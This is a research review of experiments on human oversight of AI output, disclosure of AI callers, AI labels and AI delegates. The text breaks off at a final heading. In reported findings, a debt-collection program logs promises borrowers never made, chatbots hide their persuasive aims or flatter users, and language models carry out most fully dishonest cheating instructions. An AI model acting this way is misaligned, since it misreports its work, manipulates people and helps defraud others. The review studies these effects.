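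A partner's reliability may matter more than whether it is a machine. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which is about human inspectors, notes that people are more likely to loaf when their partner performs well. Earlier research found no loafing among people who worked after a moderately reliable human partner, and people can work harder to compensate for a poor one.

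### When a better AI gets less checking

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this pattern with a simple model. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good. She sees an AI's recommendation and can either rely on it or examine the application herself. In the model, a careful examination always gives the right answer but costs effort, *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Let *p* be the probability, given the recommendation, that the candidate is good. If she examines the application, she can expect 1 − *C*. If she relies on the recommendation, she can expect the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. She therefore examines the application only when

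*C* < *p* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.1, a recruiter whose AI leaves her 70% sure examines every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI leaves her 95% sure, she follows it without examining the applications and gets one decision in 20 wrong. If it leaves her 99.9% sure, she gets only one in 1,000 wrong. Together, the recruiter and AI become less accurate at first as the AI improves, and then more accurate. Real examinations are fallible, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains when effort only makes the right answer more likely.

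The recruiter is behaving sensibly by her own standards, because examining an application costs her 0.1 and would remove a risk worth only 0.05. The problem arises when a mistake costs her employer much more than it costs her. If an error in the floor plan could cost the property firm thousands and the technician nothing, the technician will check it less than the firm would like, however conscientiously she weighs her own time.

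Dell'Acqua tested the model with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He based the applications on an international survey of adults that included a math test, and asked the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so that there would be a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a perfect, good or less good AI, and knew which kind they had.

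Recruiters with a worse AI spent more time and effort on the applications than recruiters with a better one, and were less likely simply to accept its choice. They were also more accurate, and they improved as they learned how to work with the AI. All the recruiters who had help knew that it came from an AI, so the AI label can't explain the differences between them. They differed in how reliable their AI was and how reliable they believed it to be.

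The effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which complicates the idea that people become careless when the AI is good. These recruiters were more likely to think for themselves and improve on the AI's advice. This helped when the AI was weak but hurt when it was perfect, because any change to a perfect recommendation was a mistake. In that case they relied on the AI too little. The model does not allow for this because it assumes that people who examine an application always decide correctly.

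In a 2026 article, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School asked what the experiment implies now that AI agents write code and complete long sequences of tasks. One answer, based on the model, is that people may check less as AI systems take on longer pieces of work, even if the work is no more reliable. A thousand lines of code take more effort to check than a job application, and a higher *C* narrows the range in which checking seems worthwhile. If *C* is 0.3, the reviewer accepts anything she thinks is more than 70% likely to be right. The experiment used job applications, so it can't confirm this prediction about code.

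### When an AI label raises scrutiny

In Dell'Acqua's model, an AI label can change how much people check only by changing how reliable they think the work is. Suppose the technician believes floor plans from colleagues are right 95% of the time and plans from AI 80% of the time. If *C* is 0.1, she will accept an unlabelled plan, which she assumes a colleague drew, but check one with an AI label. If she trusts software more than her colleagues, the same label will make her stop checking. And if she thinks AI plans are nearly always wrong, she will reject the plan without looking for the error. A label increases checking when it makes people unsure whether the work is right, so its effect depends on what they already thought of human and AI work.

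People who doubt an AI's work do not always examine it more carefully. In the short-story experiment, participants rated the AI-labelled story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they spent about as long on it as the other readers did. They were also 6.6 points less likely to remember who had spoken a particular line, at roughly 79% against 86%. This recall result rests on a single question, and readers of a short story have no reason to look for errors, but Cymek and colleagues also found equal time and less attention in the inspection task. In the call centre, employees who believed that an AI had written their feedback trusted it less but did not study it more closely, and they corrected fewer of their mistakes.

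People who use an AI tool know that its output comes from an AI, but they can still check it too little. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment with consultants at a leading firm that included tasks beyond the AI's abilities. On those tasks, consultants who blindly followed the AI's output were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

A property firm that needs the technician to check an AI's floor plan would therefore do better to tell her how often such plans are wrong, and which rooms they tend to leave out, than to label the plan "AI-generated". The recruiters who worked hardest knew that their AI was not very good. Knowing where errors are likely would also make checking easier, and a payment for each error she reports would give her a financial stake in catching mistakes that could hurt the firm. None of these experiments tested such payments, which might tempt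 her to report errors that aren't there.

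## Telling customers, drivers and borrowers that the caller is a machine, 2019 to 2026

People in a laboratory who learn that their partner is a machine usually finish the task because they are paid to, but someone who gets a call from a company's software can hang up. Field experiments on such calls therefore measure whether people will deal at all with a caller they know is a machine, as well as how they treat it. These experiments involve real loans, freight and jobs, but few separate the effect of knowing that the caller is a machine from the effect of how well it does its job.

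### The sales call

In the best-known of these experiments, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019, *Machines vs. Humans*) worked with a financial services company that telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan renewal. The company randomly assigned each customer to a human worker or a voice chatbot, and all the calls followed a tight script.

The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a machine. Disclosing this before the conversation began reduced purchases by 79.7%.

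Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot knew less and had less empathy, although the same program had matched the best human sellers. Hang-ups alone did not explain the result. The Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo is a professor, describes customers as "brash and rude" once they knew.

Customers had no obligation to buy, so turning down the loan was neither dishonest nor careless. The 79.7% measures how willing people were to do business with a machine that had called them uninvited. The shorter calls are more relevant to diligence, because a customer who hangs up early may give the offer less thought, but the experiment did not measure whether customers made better or worse decisions.

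The company also varied when customers found out. According to INFORMS (2019), the journal's publisher, some learned at the start, some after the conversation and some only after they had bought something. Luo and colleagues report that late disclosure reduced the loss of sales, and recommend it to firms. It is hard to see how this helps customers, since late disclosure protects sales largely by withholding the information while they could still act on it.

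Customers who had more experience with AI also reacted less strongly, so 79.7% may overstate the effect today, when far more people are used to talking to software. A later trial, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), seems to point the same way. It compared an AI sales agent with the human chat staff of 20 websites. Every conversation with the AI included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to the AI went on to order, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff.

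Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent. The trial also can't show what effect the disclosure had, because the disclosure never varied. Visitors it put off may not have started a chat, and they would then be missing from both percentages. These shoppers had also come to the website themselves, while Luo's customers had answered the phone.

### Truck drivers

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) tested disclosure with people who had more reason to stay on the line. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches loads with trucks, phones drivers using a chatbot that asks whether they still run a certain route and could take a load. A human dispatcher settles the price later. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call.

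In the ordinary version, the chatbot greeted the driver and introduced itself as the dispatcher. In the disclosure version, it first introduced itself as the company's AI customer service (literally "intelligent customer service" in Chinese). In the online appendix's sample transcripts, it then called itself the dispatcher anyway. Other versions added interjections ("well", "super"), filler words ("um", "that, uh") or both to make the chatbot sound more human, and the last version combined both with the disclosure.

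The table shows differences from the ordinary call in percentage points. In that call, roughly 85% of drivers responded, 35% were willing to take the load and 50% shared information with the chatbot.

| Version of the call | Responded | Willing to take the load | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) | −2.9 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 | +2.4 (not significant) |
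| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 | +10.6 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 | +8.6 |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 | +7.5 |

Disclosure led about one driver in nine to drop out, but the share of all drivers willing to take the load did not fall. The 95% interval for the change in that share is about −2 to +4 points. Most of the drivers who dropped out would therefore probably have refused the load anyway. Among drivers who stayed, willingness was about 7.5 points higher than among those who stayed for the ordinary call.

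This is far from the 79.7% loss among loan customers. The difference may be that a driver with an empty truck wants to hear about loads whoever is calling, and knows that he will discuss money with a person, while the loan customers had no such reason to put up with a machine. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also took place some years apart and used different software.

UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, where Xu works, summed up the results by saying that human-like speech helped about as much with disclosure as without it. That is true of willingness to take the load but not of responding. When the chatbot used interjections and filler words, disclosure still lowered the response rate by 5.5 points, half the drop without them.

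Xu and colleagues think human-like speech made drivers trust the chatbot more, and cite the information that drivers shared, such as where their truck was. Nobody checked whether this information was true. A driver who hears "um" and "well" may also forget the announcement, or not take it in, and go on as if talking to a person. A firm could then comply with a disclosure rule and still leave people with the wrong impression. The researchers did not ask drivers afterwards what they thought they had been talking to.

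Explaining why an AI is calling may also matter. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial in which a language-model agent phones 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. For half of them, the agent adds a sentence giving a reason for using AI, such as that the customer can get an earlier appointment. The registry lists no results. Everyone due for a call on the same day was to get the same version, so a few unusual days could affect the results more than the number of customers suggests.

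### Four days of automated debt collection

Repaying an overdue loan has more to do with honesty and promise-keeping than buying something does, because the borrower already owes the money. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied an online lender in China whose customers are mostly under 30. When a borrower misses a monthly payment, the lender sends reminders on the first day and starts phoning on the second, using both human callers and a program.

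The program understands speech and replies in a synthetic voice that people easily recognise as a machine's. It confirms the borrower's name, gives the amount overdue and asks for payment within two hours. If the borrower wants longer, it extends the deadline to the end of the day but no later. It may also warn of late fees, a worse credit record and more phone calls. The program sorts the borrower's answers into seven categories, each with its own replies, and hangs up politely when an answer fits none of them.

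Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. It assigned half of these borrowers to human callers throughout. The other half got calls from the program on days 2 to 5 and from people after that. Choi and colleagues tracked how much of the overdue amount the lender collected, counting later payments for slightly less because the lender could have lent that money out in the meantime.

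On day 2, the lender had collected 9 percentage points less from the borrowers the program called. By day 5, when human callers had collected about half of the money, the gap was 12 points. Once people took over, it fell to 2 points on day 10 and 0.8 points on day 30. After a year it was still 0.7 points.

The lender left debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the program permanently, while people took over all larger debts by day 6. Choi and colleagues also compared borrowers just below this limit with those just above it, who should be alike in other ways. The program's shortfall peaked at 9 points after about a month and was still about 5 points after a year. Among borrowers with good credit scores it shrank to about 2 points, and it was largest among those with poor scores. Choi and colleagues infer that reliable borrowers mostly need a reminder, which a machine can give, while others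 need persuading.

### Promises to a machine

Both the program and the human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Looking only at the first call that each borrower answered on day 2, Choi and colleagues found that borrowers called by the program were 21 percentage points less likely to make that promise than those called by a person, and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

Borrowers who promised to pay were less likely to keep their word to the program. By the end of the day, those who had promised a person were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid than those who had promised the program. The lender's definitions should have favored the program, because a promise to it meant payment the same day, while a promise to a person could mean payment by the end of the next day. The program also got promises from fewer people, presumably the most willing, whose promises should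 have been more reliable.

Part of the difference arises because the program recorded promises that borrowers had not made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the program had recorded a promise and found no promise in 16. If the borrowers in those calls paid at the same rate as others who promised nothing, the error explains only about 3 of the 20 points.

Follow-up calls are a more serious complication. When they called back on the same day a borrower promised to pay, the program waited about three and a half hours on average, and a typical human caller about an hour and a half. Human callers had a reason to chase the money because they earned more if borrowers paid. Some borrowers may have kept their promise to a person because that person soon called again. Choi and colleagues did not find a statistically robust link between quick follow-up and payment, but they could only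 compare human callers with each other.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far on whether people keep promises to machines when breaking them is tempting. In the games with GPT-5.2, keeping a promise usually benefited the player, whereas a borrower who breaks one keeps the money for a while but faces late fees and more calls. A modest lesson for the property firm might be to let software send the reminders and have a member of staff ask the technician to commit to coming on Thursday.

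### Later payments

Borrowers whom the program called first were also more likely to be late with other payments. About 60% of borrowers called only by people missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those the program had called first. The difference was still 1.3 points for the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact with a machine alienates borrowers from the lender and that people can't fully repair the damage later.

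One of the lender's rules makes this conclusion less certain. A borrower who fell behind again usually got the same kind of first caller as before. Since most borrowers missed their next payment, many in the program's group must have had several rounds of automated calls within the year. The late payments at the end of the year may therefore reflect repeated calls from the program, or the borrowers' knowledge that only a machine would call in the first few days after a missed payment. The first missed payment after the experiment is cleaner evidence of lasting damage from four days of calls.

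To test whether a poor start with a human caller does similar harm, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, when calls work less well, or from an inexperienced caller. These borrowers paid 1.5 and 1.1 points less, respectively, on the first day, but soon caught up. The comparison is weak because a proportionate lasting effect would be very hard to detect. The program's first-day gap of 9 points left a lasting gap of 0.7, or about a thirteenth, and a thirteenth of 1.5 points is about 0.1. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a person as ineffective as the program might have done the same lasting damage.

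### Why the program collected less

The debt experiment did not test disclosure, because borrowers could tell from the voice that a machine was calling and the researchers did not vary what they knew. The program and the human callers also worked differently, so the 12-point gap reflects both the borrowers' reaction to a machine and everything the machine did worse.

On day 2, human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often than the program did. Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer time between the program's calls explains 1.7 of that day's 8.8-point gap. Human callers were also quicker to phone borrowers' parents and colleagues, which puts social pressure on borrowers. But such calls were rare on day 2, and after the lender banned them until day 5, starting in April 2022, the gap by day 4 was still 9.4 points, compared with 13.3 before.

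The program's calls were also shorter. They lasted 28 seconds on average, and human calls were 31 seconds longer after Choi and colleagues adjusted for the time of day. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the program than on a human caller within the first ten seconds, so unlike the truck drivers, they did not leave as soon as they knew. It seems that the program could not keep the conversation going, since about 22% of its calls ended in a long silence. When the lender improved the program's speech recognition and understanding, mostly between August and October 2021, collections by day 5 rose by 3 points. Borrowers were still talking to a machine, so at least part of the gap must have been due to the program's lack of skill.

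An experiment could settle how much was due to skill by giving borrowers the same caller under different labels, as Tong and colleagues did with call-centre feedback. Labelling a debt collector as an AI might do more harm than labelling the feedback did, because borrowers have a reason to look for excuses not to pay, but nobody has measured the effect in this setting.

The debts owed to the lender date from April 2021 to December 2022, before companies used language models for such calls. A language model could respond to a borrower who gets angry or explains a complicated problem, while the lender's program could only end the call. But the law limits how freely a debt collector may talk. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes a collection agent for Thailand that picks each sentence from a list the client has approved, so that lawyers can check everything it might say. Newer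 automated debt collectors may therefore sound more scripted than the technology requires.

*Emotion vs. information* (Jing, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between AI and human callers in calls from a large securities company. The AI's better information could make potential customers more interested, but its lack of empathy could make them less so. Which effect is larger probably depends on the purpose of the call, and AI seems poorly suited to asking people for overdue money.

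### Job interviews with an AI

The largest experiment with a language model that introduces itself as an AI took place in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna AI said it was an AI at the start of the interview and followed the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants in every group knew that a recruiter would review their interview and standardised test and decide whether to hire them.

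About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Even so, 9.73% of applicants in the AI group got a job offer, against 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to be hired and stay for at least a month. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but they were about as likely to accept an offer and to recommend the firm to a friend. They reported gender discrimination about half as often (3.3% against 6.0%).

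The transcripts show that the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Recruiters scored its interviews higher, but they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Nobody checked whether the answers were true. If applicants had lied more to the AI and recruiters had believed them, the people hired should have been less productive, but the 2026 version of the paper reports no decline in productivity. That makes widespread lying less likely, although harmless exaggeration could have gone unnoticed.

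The arrangement may have encouraged honesty because a person was going to hear everything. Applicants seem to behave differently when they think an AI will judge them. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes experiments in which interviewees embellished their answers for an AI evaluator. The AI scored them as highly as people who described the same qualifications plainly, but human evaluators who watched the videos generally marked them down. Explaining beforehand how the AI would evaluate the interviewees reduced the exaggeration, much as explaining the audit rules did in Paderborn.

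Other evidence on faking is weaker and mixed. In *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*, Yang, Zhang and Xie asked 200 people to imagine an interview. Those who imagined an AI interviewer were more inclined to deceive it and expected to feel less guilt. In real applications on the freelancing platform Upwork, people who thought a machine would assess them described themselves as much more analytical, according to PsyPost (2026). They may have been lying, or emphasizing a true side of themselves. Some applicants in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) admitted to tricking automated interviewers and justified this by calling the system rigid and unfair. But in an experiment with 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers, applicants invented less about themselves when AI helped to assess the video.

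When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose between the AI and a recruiter, 78% chose the AI. These applicants scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a recruiter. This resembles the coin-toss experiment in which people who had claimed more wins preferred to report on a web form, but a low test score is not a sign of dishonesty. Weak candidates may expect an AI to be more patient, or may be less afraid of embarrassing themselves in front of it.

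Employers could still use an applicant's choice of interviewer against her. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same data. In this model, a firm that ignores applicants' choices hires more people, including more poor matches, and ends up worse off. If the firm takes the choices into account, strong applicants gain and weak ones do worse than if it had assigned interviewers at random.

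All these applicants had already applied and wanted the job, but disclosure can deter more people at an earlier stage. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when told that AI would match them with employers. Participation was the same whether jobseekers were told that a person would do the matching or told nothing, so people seem to assume a human unless told otherwise. The paper links the drop to how much competition jobseekers expected.

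### Labels and critical reading

Disclosure may not make people who stay in a conversation with an AI more careful about what they believe, although policymakers often hope it will. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 Americans read an argument by GPT-4o on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The label did not significantly change how far the argument moved people, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of those with the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Among people who believed their label, the AI version was slightly less persuasive than the human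 one, but the difference was only borderline significant.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive when it included the bot's instructions. They had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy, and measured the change in their views on a 100-point scale. Without a label, people moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position, and with a prominent "AI-generated" label they moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label plus the bot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. They moved only 6.3 points, thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative.

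The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI. They did not know what the AI was trying to do, and people are poor at working this out. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in five participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards certain books, and only about one in ten did when researchers had told the chatbot to hide it. A general warning may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, including a warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

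Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation, so their experiment could not measure how many people would have left. In the calls to truck drivers, disclosure mainly affected whether people left. A company that labels its AI can therefore lose conversations without making the people who stay any more critical. The technician already knows that her AI client is software when it suggests she skip the unit behind the hatch to save time. She could better judge that advice if she also knew that the firm had told it to keep costs down.

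## AI agents that act for a person, 2023 to 2026

In most of the laboratory games, nobody received the machine's winnings, whereas the property firm would pay for any hours the technician padded. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people care more about a machine's earnings when a person collects them, so people might regain some of the care they lose with machines once they know that an AI is acting for someone.

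Researchers have since tested this with AI delegates, which decide or negotiate for a person. They have also studied the people these delegates act for, who may ask an AI to do things they would not do themselves.

### When ChatGPT decides for a partner

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played short games in pairs for real money. ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair, who still kept the earnings. In some groups ChatGPT took over at random, and in others the player chose whether it did. Most of the players on the other side made two choices, one in case their partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

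| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Coins returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Coins offered in an ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Picked the most common answer in a matching game | 69% | 60% |

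People treated ChatGPT worse in every game, even though a real person bore the loss. But some of the gaps were modest, with people returning 8% fewer coins when ChatGPT had trusted them than when a person had. The drop was far larger in the American trust game of Karpus and colleagues, where nobody received the AI's points and fewer than half as many second players split the money equally with an AI as with a person. People may therefore treat an AI considerably better when it acts for someone, but this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different payoffs and drew on different countries.

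Some of the gaps have little to do with kindness. In the matching game, each player chose one of five planets and both earned more if they chose the same one, so nobody could gain by being selfish. People apparently found ChatGPT hard to predict, and it did rarely choose the most popular planet. They were also right to trust it less with money, since it returned little. Their caution was misplaced in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated. They got no feedback between games, so they could not learn any of this as they played.

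Some players first answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, so that ChatGPT could make decisions more like theirs. This did not change how others treated their delegate. But people did change their behavior when they could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, and acted much as they did toward a person, even though they expected many partners to delegate. Players with access to ChatGPT used it slightly more when others couldn't see them using it, for 41% of decisions instead of 38%.

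Dvorak and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers in early 2023, a few months after its release. People may react differently now, although participants who had already used ChatGPT reacted about as strongly as those who had not.

People may also hold an AI delegate to a stricter standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered acceptable. They rated the same division of money lower when a language model had chosen it on someone's behalf, although the most common answer did not change. They also rated it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a machine than one from a person, but they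 did not rate a machine's refusal of an offer as less appropriate than a person's.

Unlike the computer that made low offers in Sanfey and colleagues' experiment, an AI delegate acts for a person who loses money when someone refuses its offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people may suspect that person of using the machine to avoid blame for a stingy offer. Any such suspicion had little effect on what people would accept in Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game, where the lowest acceptable offer was 4.17 coins out of 10 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person.

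### Bargaining under an AI label

In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT always acted for a person, so the results can't show how much difference that person made. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) compared an AI that acts independently with one that acts for someone.

In one experiment, 2,234 people in the United States played in groups of three, which had to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, though all three could also agree. A deal became final once at least two players had stuck to it for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5p at the start of each round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes, so stalling cost everyone money. Each group played ten rounds, and one round chosen at random determined each player's bonus.

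The screen marked each opponent as Human or AI, but people made every move. Nobody knew their own label, so players labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently. In groups with both labels, they still earned an average of 72.5p a round, about 18% less than the 87.9p earned by players labelled Human.

Players with the AI label earned less than players with the Human label, both because they were included in fewer final deals (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%) and because they received less when included (87.3p on average against 99.6p). The lower payoff when included accounts for 10.6p, or 71%, of the gap (the 12.3p difference multiplied by the average inclusion rate of about 86%). The lower inclusion rate accounts for the other 4.4p, or 29% (the difference of 4.7 percentage points multiplied by the average payoff of about 93p for an included player).

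The worse terms began with the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one human and one supposed AI offered the human 3.3 points and the supposed AI 2.4. Players labelled AI made similar offers. The gap remained about 12p even in deals that all three players accepted. In an earlier experiment with the same game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of deals. A firm that checked only whether its AI delegate had reached an agreement would therefore miss most of the earnings lost because of the label.

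The gap did not narrow over the ten rounds, although players had plenty of time to notice that the supposed AIs bargained like anyone else. The penalty was about 22p when one of the three players had the AI label, and about 12p when two did.

Godazgar and colleagues tested whether it helps to mention that an AI is acting for a person. They told half of the groups that some players might be AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0p for AI agents and 14.8p for AI delegates, so mentioning a person behind the AI did not clearly reduce it.

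Godazgar and colleagues ran an equivalence test to check whether the two gaps were the same. In this kind of test, researchers decide on the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Before the experiment, they had chosen a fifth of a standard deviation, which worked out at 7.1p. The 90% interval ran from a penalty 7.2p smaller for delegates than for agents to one 5.7p larger. Because 7.2p is just outside the limit, the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05).

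Passing the equivalence test would have shown little, because its limit is large relative to the 16p penalty. The limit is 7.1p, or 44% of the penalty, when it is based on how much players' average payoffs vary. Payoffs vary more from round to round, and using that standard deviation raises the limit to 11.8p, nearly three-quarters of the penalty. The test then passes easily (p = 0.002). Either version could find the two descriptions equivalent even if naming a principal removed a large part of the penalty.

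Players in the experiment also had no name or face to connect with the loss, because they read only that someone might have delegated. Godazgar and colleagues cite two other bargaining experiments, by Ozkes and colleagues (2024) and by Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), as evidence that people can respond more favourably to an AI when they understand that a person benefits from its earnings. Still, the property firm shouldn't assume that putting its name on the brief will make contractors treat its AI as they would treat a manager.

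About 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AI labels. Nearly a third of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they or a groupmate dropped out. Godazgar and colleagues do not break these losses down by label, so it is unclear whether uneven dropout affected the gap.

### What it costs to use AI

People can also be paid less for using AI in their own work. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues ran 11 studies with 3,846 participants, most of whom imagined being an employer (*The AI Penalization Effect*, 2025). In one scenario, participants offered a graphic designer about $49 for making an advertisement alone and $35 for making it with an AI system. They offered $54 if another designer helped, so getting help did not in itself lower the offer.

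In two of the studies, participants set real bonuses for gig workers who had written social media posts about a coffee maker. Kim and colleagues labelled the posts at random, so posts with an AI label were no worse on average than the others. In one study, 140 participants each divided a dollar among four workers. The two who had supposedly used AI got 35 cents between them, and the other two got 65 cents. In the other study, 505 participants each set a bonus of up to $5 for one worker. They gave $2.28 on average if they read that the worker had used an AI tool and $3.27 if they read nothing about it.

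Kim and colleagues attribute the lower pay to a belief that people who use AI deserve less credit. This is not necessarily prejudice, since someone who pays a bonus for effort may reasonably pay less if software did some of the work. In a scenario about a web designer's $100 bonus, lower perceived credit reduced the payment by about $27 when the bonus was merely customary, but by only about $17 when it was in the designer's contract.

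Some people will pay to punish AI users. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) describes an experiment in which workers counted small pictures in five grids and could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Each worker earned a £1 bonus for five right answers. Then 491 other people in Britain, who had 40p each, could spend some of it to destroy workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and nobody gained from the destruction.

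On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of a worker who had used the model for all five grids, against about 10% for a worker who had no access to it. Responses varied widely, and half of the participants destroyed 20% or less even for the heaviest users. Each participant also judged 13 cases, ranging from no AI use to complete reliance, which may have suggested that the degree of AI use was supposed to matter. Frequent users of language models were more forgiving as reliance increased.

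Some workers reported their own AI use, while the software recorded it for others. Workers who reported no use lost an average of 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for those the software recorded as not using AI. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to 2p. Workers who reported using the model for every grid lost slightly less than those the software recorded doing so (32% against 36%).

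These penalties give people a reason to hide their use of AI. If the technician lets a language model draft her inspection report and says so, she may lose part of a discretionary bonus. The property firm could make it easier for her to be honest by fixing the payment in advance and saying which uses of AI it allows.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Suppose a technician has an AI delegate that reads her calendar and bills a firm for her time. She might never tell it to add an hour and a half, but she might tell it to get her the best payment it can. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can have an AI cheat for them without explicitly telling it to, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

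Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each spot reported. The researchers knew the real rolls, so they could tell who lied, unlike in the coin-toss experiments. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6". They could train it on one of three sets of example reports, which ranged from honest to always claiming a six. Or they could turn a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

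About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, about 50% of those who chose examples and about 15% of those who used the dial. The results were similar whether participants had to use the program or had chosen to.

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who writes "if 3, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who asks for profit can tell herself that the program chose the method. In the inequality from the coin-toss experiments, this would reduce the inner cost of lying. Even writing rules seems to give people some distance from the lie, since those who wrote them cheated more than those who reported for themselves.

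The researchers' way of counting cheaters exaggerates the effect of the dial. They counted only the accuracy end as honest, so people who chose among the seven steps at random would be counted as honest 14% of the time, which is close to the observed figure. But the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, while random choice would lead only a sixth of them to do so. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheaters.

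Knowing that an agent was an AI had little effect on what people asked it to do, and being able to cheat without saying so had a much larger effect. In one task, 390 participants wrote instructions in plain language for a human agent and for an AI agent. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and this share did not differ clearly between the two kinds of agent. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and an AI agent to declare 82.9%.

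However, the models carried out 58% to 98% of the fully dishonest instructions, depending on the model and task, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%. The people who refused did so even though they could earn a bonus by following the instructions. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent instructions written for the other, so differences in wording can't explain it.

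A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's message that flatly forbade misreporting the die rolls. To use this safeguard, a company would need a similar sentence for every kind of cheating it could foresee, and would have to add those sentences to messages from customers who want to cheat.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In a 2022 experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, cited by Yasseri and colleagues, delegating to artificial agents encouraged people to contribute to a shared goal. Delegating may help because it commits players before they are tempted to hold back.

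### What newer models do unasked

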